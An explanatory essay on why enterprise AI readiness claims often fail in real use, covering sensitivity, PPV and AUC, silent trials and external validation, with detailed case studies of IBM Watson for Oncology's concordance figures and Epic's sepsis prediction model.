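# What failed enterprise AI deployments teach about claims that a system is ready for use

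## What it means to claim that an AI system is ready for use

Companies, hospitals and public bodies buy AI systems for tasks such as spotting patients who are getting worse, reviewing insurance claims and answering customers. Before they buy, they hear a readiness claim, which is a statement that the system suits a stated use by stated users. The claim may come from the seller, the developer or managers inside the buying organisation. Field performance is how well the system then works in real use, with its actual users, data and incentives.

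An AI system can perform much worse where it is used than its vendor reported. Epic Systems, a US vendor of hospital software, reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On that scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Researchers who ran the model on their own hospital's patients got 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

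Buyers of general-purpose models face a similar difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that automated lab tests often overestimate how useful such systems are in practice. In one of its examples, an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to spend considerable effort tidying it up before a real project could use it.

### The parts of a readiness claim

A checkable claim that an AI system is ready for use has six parts: the task, the users, the setting, the measure, the comparison and the evidence. An invented advertisement, "detects fractures with 95% accuracy", names a task and gives a number but leaves out most of the rest, so a buyer can do little with it.

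The users matter because the same tool can help some people and do nothing for others. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who performed colonoscopies with and without software that points out possible polyps. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations without the software and 39.5% with it. The experienced doctors did so in 28.3% without it and 26.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A claim that the software improves polyp detection would therefore be fair only for the less experienced doctors.

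Readers also can't always tell from a figure what setting it came from. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a review, describes a glaucoma system in Australian general practice that flagged 65% of true cases, but that result covers only the 277 participants with usable eye images. Staff could not get a usable image for a substantial share of the people in the study.

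The comparison is usually with current practice, and sellers often leave it out. The same review covers a trial of software that searches health records for signs of dementia. Among patients whose clinics used the software alone, 10.3% received a new diagnosis, against 12.4% in the comparison group. Without the second figure, the first might sound like a useful yield.

To judge the evidence that a system is ready, a buyer needs to know who ran the test, on what data and on which version of the product. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to extend a measured effect only to populations, tasks, periods, settings and AI implementations that they have specified, and only where the study's assumptions plausibly hold. If a product changes every few months, the version may be the hardest of these to keep constant.

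Readiness claims can appear outside technical documents. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a system's "intended purpose" includes what the provider states in sales and promotional material, and "performance" means the system's ability to achieve that purpose. A sales brochure can therefore help set the standard for judging the product. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) goes further, calling for institutions to provide evidence for every consequential claim, including those only implied by a screen layout or office routine. It also rejects a single accuracy threshold for all systems. This seems right, because an error rate that is tolerable when sorting post could be disastrous when sorting patients.

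### The basic accuracy measures

Suppose that a hospital runs a system that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of some infection, and that raises an alarm at 40 or above. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have the infection. That share, 5%, is the base rate. The results (all invented) are these:

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
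| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases (here, infections) that the system flags, which is 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, which is 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 40 of 135, or about 30%.

At a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the infection, the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would catch 8 cases and raise 99 false alarms. Its positive predictive value would drop to about 7%. Base rates vary this much in practice. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found sepsis in 2.2% of hospital encounters at one US health system and in 7.1% at another.

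Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide when the condition being detected is rare. The system in the table is right for 895 of 1,000 patients, but a system that never raised an alarm would be right for 950 while missing every case.

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. It does not depend on the alarm threshold. For example, five patients from the same hospital might include two who are infected, with scores of 60 and 30, and three who are not, with scores of 50, 20 and 10. They form six pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient. The infected patient has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 30 against 50), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

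Because AUC depends only on such pairs, it also does not reflect the base rate, so a model with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. AUC also depends a good deal on what the evaluator counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got an AUC of 0.86 for a sepsis model when they used one peak score per hospital stay. When they checked whether each hourly score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the same model on the same patients got 0.62.

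All these measures need a right answer to compare with. When there is none, or when it would take years to learn, evaluators often report concordance, the share of cases in which a system's advice matches that of human experts. The headline figures for IBM's Watson in cancer care were concordance rates. A system's concordance goes up when it repeats the experts' mistakes and down when it is right and they are wrong.

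### From a test score to a benefit

A buyer wants shorter waits, fewer deaths or lower costs, but the seller usually has only a score on test data. To produce the result the buyer wants, the system must be accurate on the buyer's own data, influence what users decide, improve outcomes, and keep improving them after months of use. It can fail at any of these steps even if it succeeds at all the earlier ones.

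*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why good evidence for each step in an argument may still not support the argument as a whole. One study may test a bare model on exam-style legal questions, while another tests a finished product by having lawyers check its memos. Both may be sound, but the first result need not support the second, because the studies test different things under the same label, "legal work". Reynolds also gives an example of a failed inference by vendors, who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported content, because of how the tools were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

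Researchers have studied the links between an AI system's accuracy and its effects in use most closely in medicine, where evidence of effects is scarcer than evidence of accuracy. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for published studies of 173 AI products with European certification as of March 2023. They found none for 34% of the products. For another 35%, the studies covered only feasibility or accuracy, and for 31%, at least one study examined an effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs. Of the 421 papers that they added to an earlier review, 45% were independent of the vendor. A product without published evidence may still work, since certification requires clinical evidence that companies need not make public, but a hospital has little besides the seller's word to judge it by.

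A model that does well on test data can fail on local data for trivial reasons. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, built a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which infants will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, held back for testing. They then ran it on new patients for five months without showing its output to the clinicians. The AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney. The team suspected the patients' younger ages and a shift in which side the obstructed kidneys were on, but correcting for these barely changed the AUC. Most of the drop came from the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the AUC rose to about 0.85 once the researchers saved the new ones as JPEGs.

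Kwong and colleagues ran a silent trial, in which the system works on live cases while staff cannot see its output, so that evaluators can score it before it affects anyone. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, formal guidance for such trials is still missing, and teams report them in very different ways. External validation tests a system on data from a place or time not used to build it, and the testers are people who did not build it. Kwong and colleagues tested their own model, so their trial was not an external validation, though it was evidently a hard enough test.

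A buyer can make a purchase depend on an acceptance test, which is a test in the contract that a product must pass before the buyer accepts or pays for it. NASA's *SWE-034*, a rule for the US space agency's software projects, requires managers to define the pass criteria. Its guidance calls for including them in the contract when the agency buys software from outside.

People may ignore a system even if it is accurate on local data. In one of the 54 randomised trials reviewed in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, the software found many more possibly missing diagnoses than standard practice did, but staff accepted few of its alerts and the quality of care did not measurably improve. Such failures are not the rule, since results leaned positive in 74% of the trials.

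People may also follow the system when it is wrong. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, the software led inexperienced doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. Nobody could have calculated this net gain of 2.6 percentage points from the software's accuracy alone. *The accuracy–utility gap* (Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples. Wrong advice from the AI led them to abandon a correct assessment in about 7% of consultations.

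Better decisions may not produce better outcomes either. Colonoscopy software finds more polyps, especially tiny ones, but *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that nobody yet knows whether this lowers deaths from bowel cancer. Doctors using the software also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, and these extra removals may add cost and worry without preventing any cancer. Researchers often have not measured outcomes. None of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* measured patients' health, although several had enrolled thousands of people.

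A model can stay accurate while its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and keeps treating only the patients with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours therefore lose treatment, although their tumours respond better to it. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC rises. Conversely, if doctors give effective extra care to patients the model marks as high-risk, fewer of them come to harm and the model appears less accurate. The paper's proofs cover a simplified case, but they show that a stable AUC after launch is weak evidence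 of benefit.

The last link concerns time. Patients, equipment and software versions change, and users' own skills may change too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of examinations that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their centres introduced it for routine use. The share in which they found an adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the drop. The Norwegian trial, which removed the software after a period of use, found no significant loss of skill compared with the start, and no lasting gain. But three of its seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in that final phase. It is still unclear whether using the software weakens doctors' skills, and a trial that ends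 while it is switched on cannot show this.

### Three kinds of gap

It is hard to define what it means for an AI product to "work". In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions. Fitness for the intended use is an incomplete definition because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's specification is also incomplete, because the specification may not solve the buyer's problem. They instead sorted 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 by what had gone wrong. A coarser division is enough for comparing a readiness claim with field performance.

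Sometimes the product never worked. Raji and colleagues give the example of software that supposedly detects criminality from a face, which no amount of engineering could fix because nothing in the data bears on the answer. In other cases the task is possible but the product is bad at it. They also cite a facial recognition pilot by New York's transit authority that had a reported error rate of 100%, after which the programme went ahead. Almost any honest test by an outsider would expose failures like these, but it only helps if someone acts on the result.

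Sometimes a product that worked elsewhere does not work at the buyer's site, as happened with the kidney model. The developer's figures can be accurate, so a buyer who checks only their accuracy will miss the problem. The remedy is to test the product on local cases before launch.

Sometimes a product works as built but serves a different aim from the one stated. The imagined hospital wanted to know who would benefit from radiotherapy, but its model predicted who would live longest. Neither greater accuracy nor a silent trial that scored the model on survival would have helped. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) proposes that organisations settle whether the prediction task is legitimate, and whether the data suit it, when they decide whether to build an algorithm at all. A commercial setting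 also raises the question of whose aim the system serves. For example, an insurer's software may be very good at saving money while the insurer describes it as a guide to what patients need.

One system can have more than one of these gaps, and a buyer cannot tell which ones from poor results alone. Kwong and colleagues had access to the code, the images and the clinicians, and they still tried two wrong explanations before they identified the file format as the cause. A hospital that licenses a closed product has access to much less.

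## IBM Watson in cancer care

IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer system, became famous when it won the US television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then adapted it for medicine, and people often confuse the two main cancer projects that followed. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston commissioned the Oncology Expert Advisor but never used it to treat patients. Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, went on sale to hospitals around the world. IBM describes the projects as separate, although Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reports that they used the same technology.

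### MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor

MD Anderson, a public hospital within the University of Texas System, signed its first contract with IBM for the project in June 2012. Watson was meant to analyse the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients so that doctors could get treatment advice and find suitable clinical trials. By the time the hospital put the project on hold in late 2016, it had paid outside firms $62.1 million. That sum excludes staff time, infrastructure and administration. According to *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017), nobody had used the system in clinical care. Nobody had adapted it to the hospital's new patient record system either, so it could reach only out-of-date data. Trying to run it on current patients, without showing doctors the results, would have exposed that problem at once.

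The university system's auditors found that MD Anderson had skirted procurement rules when it bought the project, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures*. The project's leader, Lynda Chin, did not regard it as an IT project, so it bypassed the hospital's usual IT controls. The vendor Databahn's blog post *MD Anderson IBM Watson* quotes another finding, that the hospital paid contractors' invoices in full whether or not the contractors had delivered the agreed services.

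Part of IBM's pay depended on results. In the critical commentary *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, Dinsmore quotes a contract clause that would have given IBM about a third of the value MD Anderson derived from Watson, with a minimum of $450,000 a month. But the clause applied only once the system was fully operational. Until then, MD Anderson apparently carried most of the risk. An acceptance test at each stage could have shifted some of that risk to the contractors.

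The project also grew before anyone outside MD Anderson had tested the system. About 18 months in, the team asked for another $14 million to expand from one type of leukaemia to six, and the focus later moved to lung cancer. MD Anderson had planned pilots at two other hospitals, according to a Forbes report that Best Practice AI quotes, but never ran them. Chin told the auditors that potential partners lacked interest and that compliance and security reviews of the cloud database took too long. Dinsmore thinks these explanations conflict, though both could be true if different hospitals had different objections.

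IBM called the project a success that "likely could have been deployed had MD Anderson chosen to take it forward", and said that the system's recommendations agreed with experts 90% of the time. The auditors had examined procurement and expressly gave no opinion on whether the system worked, so they did not contradict IBM. But Becker's Hospital Review reports the 90% figure without the cancer type, the number of cases or a description of the experts. If the experts worked at MD Anderson, the figure would also be little evidence of how the system would perform at other hospitals, which the missing pilots were meant to test.

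Chin later told the medical news site STAT about two technical obstacles (Ross and Swetlitz, 2017, *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*). Medical records were full of abbreviations, errors and shorthand, which the team spent many hours teaching Watson to read. The second obstacle was that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which small groups respond to which treatment. The hospital could have foreseen this problem in 2012, because it already knew roughly how many patients it had.

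### Where Watson for Oncology's advice came from

The same investigation is the fullest account of how IBM built and sold Watson for Oncology. Scientific American's reprint dates the original to September 2016, which must be a misprint for 2017, since the article covers the end of the MD Anderson partnership in February 2017. By then IBM had been selling the product for three years, for $200 to $1,000 per patient, and more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it.

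A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details, such as age, tumour type and earlier treatment. The system then sorted possible treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (orange or yellow) and "not recommended" (red). It learned this sorting from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, so a green label meant that the hospital preferred the treatment. The doctors specified how they would treat patients with given characteristics, then corrected the system's answers to test cases. For breast cancer they used more than 550 test cases, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), a paper with IBM authors.

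The system also searched the medical literature and displayed relevant articles, but its recommendation came from its training, and the articles did not always support it. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, sometimes saw Watson suggest a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, while displaying a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

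The system learned which treatments its trainers preferred, not which patients had lived longer. A STAT reporter watched three oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare it for bladder cancer. They had to decide what it should recommend when the cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors acknowledged that there were few options and little evidence, but they carried on because the format required a colour for each treatment. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called Memorial Sloan Kettering's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and considered vast experience the next best thing to randomised trials. If IBM had sold the product as a second opinion from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the description would have been fair, and many hospitals might still have wanted it.

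An IBM sales representative said that the company's cancer system could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, denied that relying on one hospital created any bias: "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have." IBM later said that DiSanzo had been talking about Watson in general.

Some customers misunderstood what they had bought. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, believed that Watson's database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. IBM had disclosed in press releases that Memorial Sloan Kettering was the only trainer. Customers seem to have missed that the hundreds of journals Watson could draw on had no part in choosing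 the treatment. IBM could easily have stated this beside each recommendation.

IBM told STAT that cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the product before hospitals used it. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) cites a report from that hospital of more than 90% agreement between Watson and clinicians in 103 patients with breast cancer. Specialists there had also trained the system, so the result shows that it had learned what they taught it. This is far from external validation, which would compare the system with doctors who had not trained it.

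### How often doctors agreed with it

IBM's main public evidence for Watson for Oncology was concordance, or how often the system agreed with doctors. IBM wrote on its blog that the system "agrees" with expert physicians in the vast majority of cases, and cited the Manipal cancer centre in Bangalore, India, where agreement was 96% for lung cancer, 93% for rectal cancer and 81% for colon cancer.

An earlier study at Manipal shows how much such figures depend on what counts as agreement. Researchers compared Watson's advice in 638 breast cancer cases with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who decide treatments together. The overall agreement rate was 90%, but Fierce Biotech's *IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options* also lists rates of 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for cancers that had. Rates of 80% and 45% cannot average 90%,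 so the figures must be based on different definitions. The lower rates probably counted only "recommended" treatments, while the 90% also counted those "for consideration", as OncLive's *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test* reports.

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients in China, India and South Korea. It found that Watson classed the doctors' choice of treatment as "recommended" or "for consideration" in 81.5% of cases, and as "recommended" in 52.7%. The first figure may be slightly low, because the paper's own counts by cancer stage add up to 84%. The two rates cover somewhat different sets of studies, but seven of the studies gave a full breakdown, covering 1,738 cases. The doctors' choice was "recommended" in 55% of these, "for consideration" in 29% and "not recommended"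 in 10%. Watson did not offer the treatment in the remaining 6%.

The effect varies by cancer. These rates come from the counts that Zhou and colleagues give for cancers where both definitions cover the same patients:

| Cancer | Cases | Agreement, "recommended" only | Agreement, either category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 890 | 61% | 89% |
| Rectal | 148 | 82% | 90% |
| Lung | 374 | 36% | 80% |
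| Stomach | 107 | 30% | 58% |

The looser definition has some merit, because oncologists often have several reasonable options, and a system that lists the doctor's choice as an acceptable alternative has not really contradicted the doctor. But listing more alternatives tends to raise the looser rate, and a system that put every treatment under "for consideration" would score 100%. To know how often Watson's first choice would match its own, a hospital needs the stricter rate, which would have been 36% for lung cancer.

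Agreement also differed between hospitals treating the same disease. For stomach cancer, Choi and colleagues cite 78% in Thailand and 21.8% in China, and they found 87.7% among 65 patients at their own hospital in South Korea, or 41.5% on the stricter count. According to one passage of their paper, the tumour board decided before Watson analysed the cases, but according to another, it decided with Watson's options in view. If the doctors did see Watson's options first, that could have raised the rate. A later review, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023), lists rates for colorectal cancer from 48.9% to 91%. The lowest comes from a Korean study that reported only "recommended" matches separately, so some of this spread also reflects how matches were counted.

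Much of the rest reflects differences between countries. In half of the 38 cases where the Korean board did not choose a "recommended" treatment, it had chosen S-1 alone after surgery. S-1 is a chemotherapy drug that doctors use routinely in Korea but not in the US. In a Chinese study of lung cancer that Zhou and colleagues discuss, agreement was 65.8%, or a calculated 93.2% if two drugs used in China were added to Watson's options. Elsewhere, doctors passed over Watson's first choice because the national insurer did not pay for it. These disagreements do not show that Watson's advice was medically wrong, but patients cannot benefit from drugs they cannot get or afford.

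The studies had other weaknesses. Ross and Swetlitz found that all but one of those public by September 2017 came from paying customers, included IBM staff among the authors, or both. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020) point out in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* that IBM regularly released new versions, and that many papers did not specify which one they had tested. A pooled agreement rate therefore averages results from different versions. Tupasela and Di Nucci also relay criticisms by Enrico Coiera, a medical informatics researcher, of the published version of the Manipal breast cancer study, which reported 93% agreement. He objected that the study left out many patients and calculated agreement twice, which allowed oncologists to change their preferred treatment in between.

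### Why agreement cannot show benefit

Suppose two systems each agree with a tumour board in 90 of 100 cases. In the other ten, the first system is right and the board is wrong, while the second recommends drugs that would harm the patient. A hospital should want only the first system, yet both have a concordance rate of 90%, because the rate measures how often a system agrees with the board and not whether its disagreements are correct or harmful.

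The rate also counts a disagreement over two similar drugs the same as one that could endanger the patient. Zhou and colleagues describe a patient with lung cancer and active tuberculosis for whom Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first because they feared that the recommended treatment would spread it and quickly kill the patient.

The cases of agreement do not show benefit either. When Watson recommends what the doctors would have done anyway, the treatment stays the same, so the gain can only be reassurance or saved time. Oehring and colleagues mention a study in which doctors saw Watson's options for breast cancer patients and changed their decision in 5% of cases. Any effect on the patients' health had to come from those changes, and a study would have to follow the affected patients to find out whether they did better as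 a result.

Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, accepted part of this. Fierce Biotech reports that he thought the Indian breast cancer study was not meant to prove either side right, but that its 90% rate showed the system was useful. He also dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson, asking whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison seems to me a weak defence.

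Cancer patients without Watson still had doctors, so the question was whether Watson's advice was better than the doctors'. This differs from jumping without a parachute, where the outcome is already known.

McNamara and colleagues came closer to testing this. They showed breast cancer cases to oncologists at a New Jersey cancer centre, first without Watson's advice and then with it. Breast cancer specialists barely changed their answers. Ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers chose a treatment from Watson's two acceptable categories in 75.5% of case reviews without help and in 95.3% with it. The paper describes this as an improvement in treatment decisions, but it measured improvement by agreement with Watson, so the result shows only that the non-specialists followed Watson's advice. There is some reason to think their decisions did improve, since the specialists' unaided choices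 had matched Watson's acceptable options 87.9% of the time. A better test would have had independent specialists grade the non-specialists' answers without knowing which ones Watson had influenced.

### Tests in Denmark, the Netherlands and Thailand

Rigshospitalet, a leading hospital in Copenhagen, tested Watson for Oncology before deciding whether to buy it. Its oncologists entered 31 virtual patients and compared the system's advice with their own practice. One of the doctors told Tupasela and Di Nucci that the oncologists agreed completely with about a third of the advice, found another third acceptable, and considered the last third seriously flawed. The widely reported agreement rate of 33% counts only the advice they agreed with completely. With so few cases, the true rate of complete agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 50%, but even 50% is far below the figures in IBM's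 publicity.

In CPH Post's *Computer system could kill rather than cure, doctors warn* (2017), Leif Panduro Jensen, the head of the hospital's cancer centre, said that Watson had suggested drugs that a patient should never receive again because they would be fatal. The Danish doctors blamed the system's reliance on US guidelines and on US studies, some of which they considered biased. Jensen said that the hospital had proposed giving Watson the newest European methods and repeating the test, but that this did not seem to fit IBM's development plans. The hospital did not buy the system. Its test was small and informal, and it measured agreement, which is a limited measure. But it answered the hospital's immediate question, whether the advice suited Danish patients, before the advice could affect anyone.

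In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, the Dutch researchers Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) describe a more systematic test that also needed no real patients. They took the Dutch guideline on chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer and identified each characteristic that could change the recommended treatment, such as the tumour's stage. They then created 190 imaginary patients with different combinations of these characteristics. In 36% of the cases, Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline did not support, and in another 51% it offered such chemotherapy "for consideration". The researchers found no such conflicts when they repeated the comparison with US guidelines.

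This second comparison shows that the conflicts came from the guidelines, and that for this task the system did roughly what a US hospital would expect. The 36% is not an estimate for real patients, because the test gave rare combinations as much weight as common ones. Still, a hospital could have entered the whole set of cases in about a working day, since each took about a minute and a half after some practice.

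Neither test could show who was right when Watson and the local doctors differed. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) tried to find out in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, an IBM-funded study at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They paired Watson's "recommended" options with the treatments patients had actually received, giving 313 pairs. Where the two differed, a panel of experienced oncologists from the hospital judged both without knowing which was Watson's.

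In 219 pairs (70%), the treatments were identical or the panel accepted both. Of the other 94 pairs (30%), the panel rejected only Watson's treatment in 47, only the hospital's in 19 and both in 28. Overall, it rejected Watson's treatment in 24% of pairs and the hospital's in 15%. The gap was widest in lung cancer, where the panel rejected only Watson's treatment 19 times and only the hospital's 4 times. In breast cancer, the counts were close, at 18 and 15.

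A plain concordance study would have counted all 19 cases in which only the hospital's treatment was unacceptable as failures by Watson. The blinded design corrects that but has other limits. "Acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's practice, which favours the hospital. Conversely, the researchers included only cases where Watson's options were available in Thailand, which removed a common cause of disagreement. The panel judged treatments from 2017 and 2018 in 2019, after practice had changed. It did not review the 166 identical pairs, so any mistake that Watson and the doctors shared counted as a success. Even so, a study like this before Watson's launch would have given buyers a much better idea of the product's quality than any of the agreement rates did.

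### Where doctors found it useful

Many doctors who used Watson for Oncology valued it. At Manipal, S.P. Somashekhar said the tumour board could discuss only one case in six, and Watson gave an answer in seconds for the rest. Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center said it saved doctors from searching the literature for survival rates. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, Uhn Lee thought it helped junior doctors challenge their seniors, because everyone could see the evidence on a screen. In a Chinese study of colon cancer cited by Zhou and colleagues, Watson took 7.3 minutes per case and a tumour board took 15.5. A good search tool might have provided several of these benefits without recommending treatments.

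The most promising setting was a hospital with no cancer specialists, UB Songdo Hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. Doctors there followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad, told Ross and Swetlitz that patients who would otherwise have seen generalists were now getting top-level expertise. Chen's company owned most of the Mongolian hospital, so Chen was not a neutral source, but the reasoning is plausible. Advice that adds nothing for a specialist in Bangkok may be much better than what a generalist would decide alone. Some of the Danish doctors who rejected Watson for their own hospital also thought it might help hospitals with less expertise.

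A system that is sometimes badly wrong is also most dangerous in places with few specialists. Specialists in Copenhagen recognised Watson's potentially fatal suggestion, but a generalist might not have, and near-total compliance in Ulaanbaatar suggests that few people there were overruling the system. According to Tupasela and Di Nucci, Coiera objected that the Indian study did not yet support using Watson where expertise was scarce. That seems right, because agreement with specialists at a large Indian centre does not show how generalists elsewhere would use the advice, or whether their patients could get the drugs. To settle the matter, researchers would have needed to compare the care generalists gave with and without Watson.

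### The internal documents and the sale of Watson Health

In July 2018, STAT reported that internal IBM documents from the previous year contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" (quoted in Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). In one example, according to the technology magazine Computable, Watson suggested a drug for an older man with lung cancer and apparent severe bleeding, although the drug could make the bleeding worse. The documents also recorded customer complaints. A doctor at Jupiter, the Florida hospital whose staff had spoken of a worldwide consultation, told IBM that the product was junk and added nothing in most cases.

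According to the documents, part of the problem was that Watson was trained on a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real ones. Hypothetical cases can be useful, and the Dutch researchers used them well for testing. But when doctors invent cases for training, they invent the patients they expect and may leave out complications such as bleeding or tuberculosis. Real cases would have helped with that, but they would not have taught Watson which treatments work best as long as the doctors' preferences were still treated as the correct answers.

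Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the advice about the bleeding patient came from a test and that no real patient had received the treatment. IBM told the news site Gizmodo that 230 hospitals were using Watson for Oncology and that it had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, according to Best Practice AI's *IBM Health's Watson for Oncology is criticised*. The hospital's reply is a fair point about harm, and tests are meant to find bad advice. IBM's figures show how widely hospitals had adopted the product, but not whether its advice was safe. More troubling for buyers, IBM had a list of errors in 2017, while its public evidence consisted mostly of agreement rates. If IBM had sent that list to its customers, they could have checked their own cases for similar mistakes.

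In 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The sale is evidence of commercial disappointment, but it does not show the medical quality of the cancer product, which researchers had still not established. In 2023 Oehring and colleagues published their review of 31 studies, 23 of which were about Watson for Oncology, and concluded that the effectiveness of such systems needed further research.

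## Epic's sepsis prediction model

IBM promoted Watson for Oncology with agreement rates, which hospitals could easily misread. Epic Systems instead reported a standard accuracy score for its sepsis model, an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Any hospital that ran the model could calculate the AUC for its own patients, but many evidently did not, since Wong and colleagues report that US health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them locally.

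Sepsis damages organs, and one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing, so a reliable early warning would be valuable.

### How the model works and how it spread

The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of developing sepsis and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record. These items include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*). Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

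Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and offered it inside its record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used. The model could therefore read a customer's current records from the start, which MD Anderson's Watson project was never able to do. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Wong and colleagues date its release to 2018, although the University of Colorado's health system already had a licence in 2017.

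Epic told customers in an information sheet that the model could distinguish a patient with sepsis from one without it at least 76% of the time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. For their review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) looked up the source of that figure. They found a confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, with no central estimate, in a document available only through institutions with access.

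### The University of Michigan's test

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model based on its scores for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalizations, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63, and the sample was large enough to rule out chance as the reason for the gap from Epic's reported performance, though a far smaller sample would have revealed it. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the septic patients, or 67%.

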